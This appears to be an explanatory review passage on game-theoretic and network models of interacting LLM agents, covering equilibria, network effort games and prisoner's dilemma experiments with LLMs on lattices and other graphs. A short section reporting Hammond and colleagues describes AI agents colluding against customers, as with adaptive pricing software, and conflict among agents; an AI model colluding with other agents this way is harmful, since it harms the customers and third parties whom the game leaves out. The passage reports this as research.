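# Game-theoretic and network models of interacting LLM agents

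## Writing a group of language-model agents as a game on a network

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices. A network game adds a graph, a set of points joined by links, that specifies whose choices affect whom. Economists developed both tools to study people and firms, and researchers now apply them to groups of LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model that receives a goal and some information in a prompt and returns actions, such as a price, a bid or a contribution to a common fund. These agents increasingly negotiate, compete and divide resources with one another, sometimes within one company's system and sometimes for owners with different interests.

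To write a group of language-model agents as a game, a modeller has to state what each agent gains from every possible outcome. The modeller can then work out where the group would end up if every agent pursued its own gain, and run an experiment to check whether the group ends up there.

### Players, strategies, payoffs and information

*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research using the four elements of any game: players, strategies, payoffs and information. Suppose three households have gardens in a row and all have snails. The households are the players. Each chooses an action, which here is how many hours to spend clearing snails. A household's payoff is a number assigned to each combination of the households' choices, such as the lettuces it saves minus the effort it spends. The payoff depends on the hours worked next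 door because snails crawl under fences. Information is what a household knows when it chooses, such as how long the neighbours worked last week.

A strategy can be a single action or a probability distribution over actions, called a mixed strategy. When the same players meet repeatedly, a strategy has to cover every history they might see, so Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, writes it as a function from each possible record of past play to probabilities over the player's actions. An LLM agent's strategy is usually called a policy, which is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent turns what it has seen into an action.

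Equilibrium is not among the four elements, because it follows from them. A solution concept is a rule that picks out the outcomes a game is predicted to have, and the usual one is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices a* such that

uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every alternative action aᵢ,

where uᵢ is player i's payoff and a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's choices. In words, no player gains by changing only its own choice. A choice that does as well as possible against given choices of the others is a best response, so an equilibrium is a set of mutual best responses. A game can have several equilibria, and an equilibrium can be bad for everybody in it.

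When the player is an LLM agent, its goal comes from the prompt. The system prompt in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) describes the agent's role in the game and its objective (its own equilibrium play, for instance, or the welfare of the group), and includes a record of earlier rounds. The payoffs therefore take two forms, a function that the modeller uses to score the game and text that the agent reads. Some experiments leave out the text and let the agent infer its incentives from a story.

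Sampling supplies the random policy. A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and draws from them, so the same prompt can yield different actions on different runs. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, gives the policy the form

aₜ ∼ π_θ(aₜ | I, oₜ, mₜ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, I for its fixed instructions, oₜ for what it observes at step t and mₜ for what it retrieves from memory.

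On present evidence, this randomness is mostly not the kind that a mixed strategy needs. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin; one wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. A predictable player loses, so the only equilibrium is mixed. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that models without a randomising tool played nearly pure strategies. Even when told what probabilities to use, they usually picked the action with the higher one. Access to a random-number device largely fixed their execution of mixed strategies, though some models declined to use it as their own prize rose. To learn an agent's policy, a modeller has to run the prompt many times and count how often the agent chooses each action.

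An agent's memory is held in its context window, the text that the model can read at one time. If the prompt omits last round's moves, the agent has no record of them. Experimenters can therefore control the information in these games far more tightly than they could with human subjects. Under the prompt described above, each player writes a short structured summary of every round instead of keeping the full transcript, so what it writes affects what it can respond to later.

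### Three networks

Describing who is connected to whom usually takes more than one graph. The *interaction network* shows whose actions affect whose payoffs. If three households have gardens in a row, and clearing snails helps only the gardens on either side, this network is a line of three. The *observation network* shows who can see whose past actions. Suppose the household at one end can see the whole row from an upstairs window, while the other two see only next door. The link between the two end households then runs in one direction, because only one of them can see the other. The *communication network* shows who can send messages to whom. Here it might be a telephone list that leaves one household out.

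Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, build their experiments on this separation because the operator of a market or a supply chain can rarely change who deals with whom but can often decide what each agent sees. All their agents play in the same game, a link from agent i to agent j lets i see j's past actions, and no agent can send messages. For messages, *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) uses a table of zeros and ones in which the entry for i and j is 1 if agent i sends messages to agent j. The same notation works for all three networks.

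*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses two games to illustrate how adding a message link between agents can affect cooperation. In each game, two agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or to defect, that is, to take a private gain at the other's expense. In the silent version, they could see only each other's past moves. One defected in round 6 to "probe the opponent's strategy", after which the two retaliated and forgave at different times. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to return to cooperation, and they defected through round 30. In the version with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, then signalled their intentions and cooperated again in round 18. The two games were chosen to give an intuition, so they illustrate a mechanism but don't establish how often it occurs.

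Four shapes of graph recur in the experiments. In a complete graph, every agent is linked to every other. In a lattice, each agent is linked only to its nearest neighbours, like the squares of a chessboard. In a hub graph, one or a few agents have many links and the rest have few. A barbell graph has two dense clusters joined by a narrow bridge. A habit that starts in one half of a barbell can settle there long before it reaches the other half, whereas in a complete graph it can pass directly between any two agents.

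### Standard games and the failures they describe

Most of the payoffs come from a few textbook games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Typical payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a player who defects alone, with 0 for the other. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium. A public-goods game extends this conflict between individual and shared interests to a group. Everyone shares the benefit of a common pool, but each unit a player contributes returns less than one unit to that player. Players are therefore tempted to free-ride, which means sharing the benefit while leaving others to contribute.

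In a coordination game, players gain by choosing the same action, as drivers do when they all keep to the same side of the road. There are several equilibria, and the difficulty is getting all the players to the same one. In a congestion game, a road, bar or server becomes less useful as more players choose it, so the group does best by spreading out.

The price of anarchy measures how much the players lose when each pursues its own payoff. It is the highest achievable welfare (the sum of all players' payoffs) divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it is 6/2 = 3.

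In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) connect these kinds of incentives to the ways groups of AI agents can go wrong. They ask whether the agents share an objective and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same objective act in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which cars move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, although each driver was competent by its own rules. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

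*Conflict*, in their broad sense, is any outcome among agents with partly differing objectives that could be changed to make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Examples include overfishing, arms races, mutual defection and an empty common pool.

*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, typically among parties who are supposed to compete. After German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28% in places where two stations competed with each other. Hammond and colleagues read this as a strong sign that the programs, which were not language models, had adapted towards collusion.

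The prisoner's dilemma can also represent collusion. Two sellers who each choose a high or a low price are playing this game. Mutual cooperation counts as a success in the game, but it means that both sellers charge the high price and their customers overpay. The customers are not players, so the game's measure of welfare leaves them out. Whether cooperation is a good result therefore depends on which parties the modeller included as players. Of the three failures, Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at modelling one another, while more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse.

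### How a graph changes an equilibrium

None of these definitions gives the network any work to do yet. The standard account of its effect comes from Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, who studied games in which each player chooses an amount of effort. Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, gives an accessible version. In its simplest form, player i's payoff is

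uᵢ = (1 + d·sᵢ)·xᵢ − ½xᵢ²,

where xᵢ is the player's own effort, sᵢ is the total effort of its neighbours on the graph, and d is the strength of a link. The first term is the benefit of effort and the second its cost. One more unit of effort brings in 1 + d·sᵢ and costs xᵢ, so the best response is to raise effort until the two are equal: xᵢ = 1 + d·sᵢ. An agent without neighbours chooses 1.

When three agents are in a line, each end agent has one neighbour and the middle agent has two. Each end agent therefore chooses effort x = 1 + dy, where y is the middle agent's effort, and the middle agent chooses y = 1 + 2dx. Solving these equations gives x = (1 + d)/(1 − 2d²) and y = (1 + 2d)/(1 − 2d²). The table compares the line with three unconnected agents and with a triangle, the complete graph formed by linking the two ends.

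| Graph | d = 0.3: each end | d = 0.3: middle | Total | d = −0.3: each end | d = −0.3: middle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Line | 1.59 | 1.95 | 5.12 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 2.20 |
| Triangle | 2.50 | 2.50 | 7.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.88 |

The agents are identical throughout. Only their positions and the sign of d differ.

With d = 0.3, a neighbour's effort makes one's own effort more productive, as among colleagues on a joint project. Economists call such efforts strategic complements. If all three agents start at 1, the middle agent responds to two neighbours and moves to 1.6, while each end responds to one and moves to 1.3. They keep responding to each other's increases in smaller and smaller steps, until the middle reaches 1.95 and the ends reach 1.59. Ballester and colleagues proved that equilibrium effort is proportional to a measure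 called Bonacich centrality, which counts all the paths through the graph that start at a player and gives longer paths less weight. They also asked which player's removal would reduce total effort most. In this line it is the middle agent, whose removal lowers the total to 2, while removing an end lowers it to 2.86. An equilibrium exists only if the feedback is weak enough to die out, which for this line means a d below about 0.71.

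With d = −0.3 the efforts are strategic substitutes, so an agent wants to do less when its neighbours do more. *Learning Quadratic Games on Networks* (2018) notes that neighbours tend to choose similar amounts under complements and dissimilar amounts under substitutes. On the line, for example, the middle agent makes little more than half the effort of an end agent. This is the case in the snail problem, where the middle garden gets 0.51 units of protection from the work on both sides and adds 0.49 of its own, for a total of 1. An end garden gets 0.15 from next door and must supply the other 0.85. A central position, which raised effort before, now lowers it because the middle agent can rely on two neighbours.

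Whether the middle agent benefits from its position depends on the payoffs. Under the payoff formula above, a negative d means that neighbours' work reduces the return on an agent's own work, and the middle agent is worst off, with a payoff of 0.12 against 0.36 for each end. In a public-goods game of the kind that *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* (2016) analyses, neighbours' effort can replace an agent's own because it supplies the same good, and then the middle agent gains from the work around it. Both payoffs can produce the same efforts, so an experimenter who doesn't know the payoffs cannot tell free-riding from discouragement by observing what agents do.

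The equilibrium is also inefficient when efforts are complements. Each agent ignores how its effort benefits its neighbours, so with d = 0.3 all three do too little. A planner who maximised the sum of payoffs would set effort at 5.71 for the end agents and 7.86 for the middle one, raising welfare from 4.42 to 9.64, a ratio of about 2.2. Golub derives a formula for the price of anarchy in such games that depends on the graph only through the largest eigenvalue of its table of link strengths. For this line the formula gives 2.19, which is the worst-case ratio when each agent's productivity on its own can also vary.

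### A benchmark or a prediction

All these numbers rest on the assumption that every player tries to raise its own payoff. Developers train an LLM agent to continue text and to give answers that people or automatic graders rate highly, not to raise its payoff in a game. It receives the payoff table only after training, as more text. An equilibrium may therefore be a benchmark for the agents' behavior but a poor prediction of it.

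*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests this doubt with a game in which six players hold 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability p. On average, the group does best by paying nothing when p is below one half and exactly 120 when it is above. Four of the five commercial models tested paid roughly an equal share, 20 units, at every positive level of risk. Strong risk aversion could explain those payments, but not why four of the five also paid when p was zero and contributing only lost the player money.

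The original prompt did not state the player's goal. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own final cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average payment at zero risk dropped from 18.0 units to 0.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 19.9 to 1.4, while Grok 4.20's barely changed. So part of the gap came from a missing objective, which a modeller can supply, but the rest is harder to remove. Even with the goal in the prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying its share at high risk. Under the original prompt, three of the models mostly answered correctly when asked which course paid better on average, but kept paying the same amount.

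A role in the prompt can also outweigh the payoffs. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. In scenarios where polluting was the Nash equilibrium, agents with written personas almost never reached it, even when given the full payoff table. With the table and no personas, two Qwen models reached it in 65 to 90% of runs, while the Llama and Mistral models never did. All four models were small and open, and the exact rates may not carry over to larger ones. Manoranjan and Gaikwad explicitly use the equilibrium to check whether behaviour follows the incentives, and do not claim that the agents ought to reach it.

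Agents can also gain by departing from equilibrium. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of thirteen models that it was playing another copy of itself, then had the copies play once without messages. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of seven kinds of two-player game. Several smaller models did far worse than equilibrium in games that reward choosing different actions. Copies that reason alike tend to choose the same action, which helps in some games and hurts in others, whereas a mixed Nash equilibrium assumes that the players randomise independently.

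The best theoretical case for predicting equilibrium comes from repeated games. Kang proves that LLM agents that sample their actions instead of maximising their payoffs still come close to a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. The proof assumes that the agents learn their opponents' strategies from past play, that their responses to what they have learned become nearly optimal over time, and that their initial beliefs give some weight to what the opponents really do. It excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors. Experiments with one small reasoning model in five repeated games agreed with the theory.

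How often deployed agents meet those conditions is an open empirical question. Against scripted partners with fixed rules, the models that Huynh and colleagues tested played the exact best response in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best response was the equal share that the models favoured anyway. Ten rounds is a short time to learn, though. Knowing that play will be near *some* equilibrium also doesn't narrow the prediction much, because a repeated prisoner's dilemma among patient players has equilibria with permanent defection and others with lasting cooperation. Other theorists keep the idea of equilibrium but modify it. Some let the players choose prompts, as in *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025), and others allow for noisy best responses (quantal response equilibrium) or correlated choices (correlated equilibrium).

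## The prisoner's dilemma on fixed networks

Biologists found that a fixed network is one way to sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, despite the incentive to defect. If players interact only with a few fixed neighbours and copy those who do well, cooperators can survive in clusters and sometimes spread. This effect, called network reciprocity, gave researchers a reason to expect that the shape of a network would also affect cooperation among people and, later, LLM agents. For LLM agents, that reason applies only if they copy successful neighbours.

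### How clusters of cooperators survive

In the simplest version of the game, a cooperator incurs a cost c for each of its neighbours, and each neighbour receives a benefit b. A defector incurs no cost and provides no benefit. Each player makes one choice that applies to all its neighbours, so a cooperator with k neighbours, i of whom cooperate, earns bi − ck, and a defector with j cooperating neighbours earns bj.

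*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) added a rule for how strategies spread. At each step a random player dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with a copy of themselves. Neighbours with higher payoffs are more likely to win. The same rule also describes a player that drops its strategy and copies a neighbour's, favouring the more successful neighbours.

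Suppose the players stand in a ring, so that k = 2, with b = 3 and c = 1. A block of cooperators borders a block of defectors:

… C₃ C₂ C₁ D₁ D₂ D₃ …

If D₁'s place becomes empty, C₁ and D₂ compete for it. C₁ receives 3 from C₂ and loses 2, so it earns 1. D₂ has only defecting neighbors and earns 0, so the place is more likely to go to a cooperator. If C₁'s place becomes empty, the competitors are C₂, which earns 6 − 2 = 4, and D₁, which earns 3 from C₁. In both cases the cooperator leads by b − 2c, which is 1 here. With b = 1.5, the cooperator would trail by 0.5, and the block of cooperators would tend to shrink.

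C₁ earns less than D₁, the defector right beside it. Cooperation spreads anyway because the rivals for an empty place stand on either side of it, and the cooperator is more likely to have another cooperator behind it. For graphs in which everyone has k neighbours, Ohtsuki and colleagues calculated that the competing cooperator has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than the competing defector. That neighbour is worth b, while cooperating costs ck, so selection favours cooperation when

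b/c > k.

Selection "favours" cooperators if a single cooperator in a population of N takes over with probability greater than 1/N, its chance if payoffs had no effect. The derivation assumes a large population and payoffs that only slightly affect who copies whom. In simulations, the rule also worked fairly well on graphs whose nodes have different numbers of neighbours, with k as the average number. On a complete graph, selection always favours defectors.

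The result depends on the copying rule. If a player can also keep its own strategy, the threshold rises to b/c > k + 2. If successful players reproduce first and their offspring then replace a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation, because who spreads depends on the payoffs right at the border, where the defector earns more.

### The experiment with people

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, put 1,229 Spanish high-school students on two virtual networks. One was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each. The other was an uneven network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours, a shape that earlier simulations had marked out as especially good for cooperation. For each neighbour, a player earned:

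| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 7 | 0 |
| Player defects | 10 | 0 |

A player with three cooperating neighbours out of four earns 3 × 7 + 0 = 21 by cooperating and 3 × 10 + 0 = 30 by defecting. Against a defector, cooperating and defecting both earn 0, which makes this a "weak" prisoner's dilemma with more than one equilibrium in a single round. Universal defection is an equilibrium, and so is any pattern in which no two cooperators are neighbours. Everyone earns 0 under universal defection, while each player on the lattice would earn 28 under universal cooperation.

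Copying successful neighbours can lead to a different outcome from choosing best replies. Suppose the left half of the lattice cooperates and the right half defects. A cooperator at the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 21, while the defector opposite has one and earns 10. If each border defector copies its most successful neighbour, it switches to cooperation, and the cooperating half grows by a column. If the players instead choose their best replies for the round, the defectors keep defecting and each border cooperator switches to defection, because defecting against the same neighbours would earn it 30 rather than 21.

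A more general form of the benefit-to-cost rule leads to the same conclusion. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) gives a condition for any payoffs on a graph where every node has the same number of neighbours. With k = 4 neighbours, cooperation is favoured if 5 × 7 + 3 × 0 is greater than 3 × 10 + 5 × 0. The totals are 35 and 30, so copying of the kind that Ohtsuki and colleagues modelled would favour cooperation on this lattice.

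The students' cooperation fell instead. Over 51 rounds, it dropped quickly from about 60% to 40% and then settled near 30%, with almost the same curve on both networks. In a 59-round control treatment, the experimenters reshuffled everyone's neighbours after each round, and cooperation was low from the start.

The students responded to what their neighbours had done. They could also see what their neighbours had earned, but differences in earnings did not predict their next choices. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had cooperated too. Those who had just defected showed no clear response, or a slight tendency to exploit cooperative neighbours. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had already modelled this kind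 of behaviour and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks.

### Nine language models in the students' places

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) reran this experiment with LLM agents, keeping the graphs, the payoffs, the number of rounds and the original sequence of reshuffled links. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own earnings. It also described the agent's neighbours as human, which substantially affected behaviour. The two choices were labelled "GREEN" and "BROWN" to make the models less likely to recognise the game. In each later round, an agent saw its own last choice and payoff, along with its neighbours' last choices and their payoffs, scaled to allow for different numbers of neighbours.

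The researchers first ran nine open-weight models on the lattice and found that cooperation varied markedly among them. Qwen3 32B cooperated most. Versions of Llama with altered alignment training behaved differently from the originals. A Llama 4 model came closest to the students' average, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. Its resemblance to the human average on the lattice is therefore partly due to selection, and the other comparisons are a fairer test. The table gives the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation across players in brackets.

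| Network | Students | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| Uneven, reshuffled | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

Llama 4 reproduced the early decline in cooperation and the later levelling off. Like the students, it cooperated at similar rates on the two fixed networks. Reshuffling neighbours affected Llama 4 less consistently than it affected the students. The students cooperated about 8 percentage points less with reshuffled neighbours on both networks, but they played the treatments in sequence, so experience may explain some of that gap. Llama 4 cooperated 5 points less on the reshuffled lattice and 5 points more on the reshuffled uneven network. These small differences are uncertain because the researchers repeated the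 fixed-network runs 20 times but ran most other conditions only once.

The individual agents were much less like people. Some students cooperated almost always and others almost never, while the agents on the lattice all cooperated at nearly the same rate. If each agent had independently cooperated with probability 0.291 in each of 51 rounds, their cooperation rates would have had a standard deviation of √(0.291 × 0.709 / 51) ≈ 0.064 by chance, close to the observed 0.069. Agents this similar may also make the same mistake, such as all defecting at once. Cooperation rates varied far more on the uneven network, perhaps because the agents there had different numbers of neighbours.

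Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured the mismatch by ranking the players in each population from least to most cooperative and averaging the gap between players of the same rank. On the fixed lattice, the gap between Llama 4 and the students was 0.101. A baseline in which every player cooperated at random, with probability equal to the students' average cooperation rate, was closer to the students, at 0.085. The baseline was also closer on the fixed uneven network and the reshuffled lattice, while Llama 4 was closer only on the reshuffled uneven network. Changing the agents' personas or the randomness of their sampling made little difference, and Qwen3 32B produced similarly narrow distributions.

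The agents also differed from the students in how they chose from one round to the next. They responded to the share of neighbours who had cooperated, but often more strongly than the students did. On the lattice, using the agents to predict a student's chance of cooperating typically gave an error of about 40 percentage points after a cooperative choice and 24 after a defection. After a defection, the agents' chance of cooperating moved in the opposite direction from the students' as more neighbours cooperated. Similar averages can therefore come from different policies, which would matter to anyone using the simulation to predict how people would respond to a change in the game.

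Some students may have chosen at random, so the researchers replaced 20% of the agents with players that chose by a fair coin toss each round. On the fixed lattice, this made the fluctuations in cooperation more like those in the human data, cut the gap between ranked players from 0.101 to 0.081, and reduced the error after cooperation from 40 points to 26. It slightly increased the error in the overall level of cooperation, and on the fixed uneven network it made the match between individuals slightly worse.

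Raising the share of random players improved several of the lattice measures further. The individual distributions matched best with 50% random players, and the error after cooperation kept falling until 90% of the population was random and only 10% were language models. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that people's behaviour includes some noise, but that adding noise does not give the agents a human decision rule.

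### Graphs and personalities

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) varied both the graph and the agents' personalities. Fifty copies of a small Llama model were each given one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, a popular scheme that sorts people by traits such as "thinking" or "feeling". They played for 20 rounds with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 described earlier. Unlike the students, an agent could cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another. For each neighbour, the agent's prompt contained its own personality type, the neighbour's type, their history together and the share of all the agent's neighbours who had cooperated in the last round, but not the neighbours' earnings.

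Qiu found that both sides cooperated on 47.8% of links in a regular graph, where every agent had four neighbours. The rate was lower in small-world graphs, which are made by linking near neighbours in a ring and then moving some links to random places. It was 45.6% with a tenth of the links moved and 36.7% with half moved. In a scale-free graph, where a few agents have many links, it was 42.0%. The regular graph also had the highest rate with two other random seeds and with 100 or 300 agents.

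However, the differences between graphs were modest. Changing only the seed moved the regular graph's result between 47.8% and 64.6%, a larger difference than any change of graph produced under a single seed. Changing the model had an even larger effect. On the regular graph, a Gemma model reached 14.3% and a Qwen model 6.3%. The Gemma model did better on the scale-free graph than on the regular one.

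Qiu's explanation is that tight local clusters protect cooperators, while long-range shortcuts let defectors reach them. This fits the two small-world graphs, where the more clustered one had more cooperation, but it fits the four graphs together poorly. The clustering coefficient, which measures how often an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, was only 0.09 in the regular graph, the lowest of the four, compared with 0.34 in the small-world graph with few moved links. A ring lattice with four neighbours each would have a coefficient of 0.5, so the "regular" graph appears to have been a random graph in which every agent had the same number of neighbours. Ilami and Heydari found that clustering can also do harm when it affects who observes whom.

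Personality had a larger effect. In two-player games, "feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time and "thinking" types 22%. Qiu then gave the five best-connected agents (the hubs) in a scale-free graph the same personality and left the rest mixed. Cooperation was 67.5% when the hubs were a sociable, harmony-seeking type and 28.0% when they were a commanding, goal-driven type, compared with 43.8% when the hubs were mixed. The three conditions ranked the same way with other seeds and in larger networks.

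Part of this effect is arithmetic, because a hub that defects rules out mutual cooperation on all its many links, even if it influences nobody. Influence may add to this, since removing information about neighbours' behaviour cut cooperation from about 45% to 25%. Removing the history of a pair's moves barely changed average cooperation in two-player games, which suggests that these agents relied little on rewarding or punishing particular partners.

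### The earlier result with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, by Han, Battu and colleagues (2024), draws a stronger conclusion in its title than its data support. The study repeated an experiment by Rand and others (2014), in which people on fixed rings kept cooperating when the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, was larger than the number of neighbours, k. Han and colleagues put 8 or 25 copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on such rings, set k and b/c each to 2, 4 or 6, and told the models to pretend to be human and earn as many points as they could.

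GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the settings, and tended to alternate between more and less cooperation from round to round. With two neighbours and b/c = 6, GPT-4 cooperated more when partners changed at random than when they stayed the same, which is the reverse of the human pattern. The claim that fixed structure did not help is based on this comparison.

Yet GPT-4 did respond to the settings, tending to establish cooperation when b/c was at least k and cooperating much less as the number of neighbours grew. This pattern resembles the benefit-to-cost rule, but it could arise without any strategy spreading through the network. A cooperator's total cost is ck, so an agent that simply cooperates when the benefit is high and the total cost is low would show the same pattern. In a separate test, GPT-4 also reacted to its neighbours, cooperating readily at first among four cooperators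 and defecting more as defectors replaced them.

In all three experiments, cooperation depended heavily on the choice of model, and at least some models responded to their neighbours' behaviour. None of the three found a dependable gain from fixed links. Han and colleagues saw a loss with GPT-4, while Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues saw a small gain on one network and a small loss on the other. Qiu kept the links fixed throughout and compared only their arrangement. The prompts also set different tasks: to earn as much as possible among humans, to act out a personality, or to imitate a human player. Any of these choices could explain a difference between two of the studies, so their results cannot be pooled into one estimate of how a network affects LLM agents.

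### Programmed nodes among imitators

Fu, Chen and Christakis studied what happens when an operator places automated players, or bots, in a network of simulated people. The simulated people copy neighbours in proportion to those neighbours' success, as in the model that Ohtsuki and colleagues analysed, while the bots follow a fixed rule. "Neutral" bots add nothing to anyone's payoff. Others mirror their neighbours, so a cooperator next to a mirroring bot earns the payoff for mutual cooperation and a defector earns the payoff for mutual defection.

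In the main example, everyone has four neighbours and b/c is 3.5, slightly too low for cooperation to do well without bots. Fu and colleagues calculate from their formulas that mirroring bots give cooperation the advantage once they fill about 5% of the network, and neutral bots once they fill about 17%. Cooperation among the simulated people peaks when bots fill roughly 40 to 50% of the network, then declines.

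When there are few bots, even neutral ones help cooperation because they take places that defectors might otherwise fill. Each person then interacts with fewer other people, which works like a reduction in k. But when bots fill most of the network, they separate cooperators from one another and leave defectors with few cooperators to copy.

This result concerns fixed algorithms, not language models. A supplementary simulation uses bots driven by language models, with assigned policies such as always cooperating, and an intermediate share of bots is again best. The other players in that simulation are assumed to imitate success, and no human subjects took part. The 40 to 50% figure therefore depends on the model and its payoffs, and does not directly show how many LLM agents a real platform should add.

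### Which players copy success

Network reciprocity needs players to copy high earners. Of these studies, only the mathematical models are certain to include such copying, because their designers built it in. The students in the Spanish experiment had the information to copy high earners but did not use it. In *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Cimini and Sánchez simulated many ways of changing strategy and found that the network effect is generally absent when players ignore their neighbours' payoffs. On that account, the theory predicts no network effect for people who behave as the students did, which matches the experiment's result.

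Qiu's agents never saw their neighbours' earnings and kept one personality throughout, so they could not have copied successful neighbours. At most, they could follow the majority. In Han and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agents did see their neighbours' earnings, but the evidence suggests that they did not copy high earners either. Defectors earned more than cooperators in every network tested, so copying would have moved the agents towards defection, yet their populations remained largely cooperative.

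Whether Llama 4 agents copy neighbours who earn more is an open question. Their prompt listed every neighbour's payoff, but Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues analysed only how agents responded to their neighbours' choices. Cooperation fell to a low level under payoffs where copying should have helped it, which is indirect evidence that copying was weak or absent. A direct test would repeat the analysis from the human experiment and check whether a gap in neighbours' earnings predicts an agent's next move.

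Even a clear benefit from fixed links would not show that agents copy each other, because fixed partners also allow direct reciprocity, in which a player rewards cooperation and punishes defection. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) reviews four large experiments with people, including two in which cooperation held up when b/c exceeded k, and concludes that network reciprocity was not the cause. Simple learning can also make cooperation more common on fixed networks. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (2017) simulates players who judge their own payoffs against an aspiration level. When each player had two neighbours, they cooperated more on fixed networks than on shuffled ones at b/c = 6, but not at b/c = 2.

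The experiments with LLM agents have not refuted network reciprocity, because they have mostly tested networks without the imitation of successful neighbours that is supposed to sustain cooperation. The agents' owners could still introduce imitation. If firms replaced the prompt of a low-earning agent with that of its most successful neighbour, strategies would spread by imitation even if no agent chose to imitate. None of the three experiments included such a step.

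## Who observes whom: one experiment across six games

In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, a link between two agents usually made them play each other and let each see what the other had done. Ilami and Heydari kept the game and its payoffs fixed for ten identical agents and varied only the observation network. They asked how much the agents should see of one another and, for a given number of links, who should see whom.

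In economic theory, extra information cannot hurt someone deciding alone, because they can ignore it, but it can hurt when several people decide, because the others react to it too. Suppose two farmers know that one of their fields will flood but not which one, and both would agree to share the loss. If a forecast shows which field will flood before they sign, the farmer whose field is safe refuses, and they lose the insurance both wanted. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described effects of this kind. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later showed that people who want to match one another as well as the facts can rely too heavily on a public announcement and neglect what they know privately. A more precise announcement can then leave them worse off.

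### Six games and a budget of links

Each game lasted 20 rounds. By default, an agent saw its own history and one anonymous fact about the group's last result, such as how many had gone to the bar. An operator could add links up to a budget K. Each link let one agent see another's past actions, but not its payoffs. Ten agents have 10 × 9 = 90 possible links. The operator chose the links after round 1 and kept them for the rest of the game.

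Ilami and Heydari classed three games as broadly aligning private and group interests. In *sum-guessing*, each agent picks a number from 0 to 50 and the group tries to make the total hit a hidden target, knowing only whether the last total was too high or too low. In the *stag hunt*, an agent that hunts hare always gets 12, while one that hunts stag gets 20 if all ten agents do so and 0 otherwise. In the *bandit* game, named after slot machines, a safe option gives 10 and an unknown one gives 24 after a deduction of 8. The unknown option is worth the same to everyone, and the group summary shows the best reward found so far.

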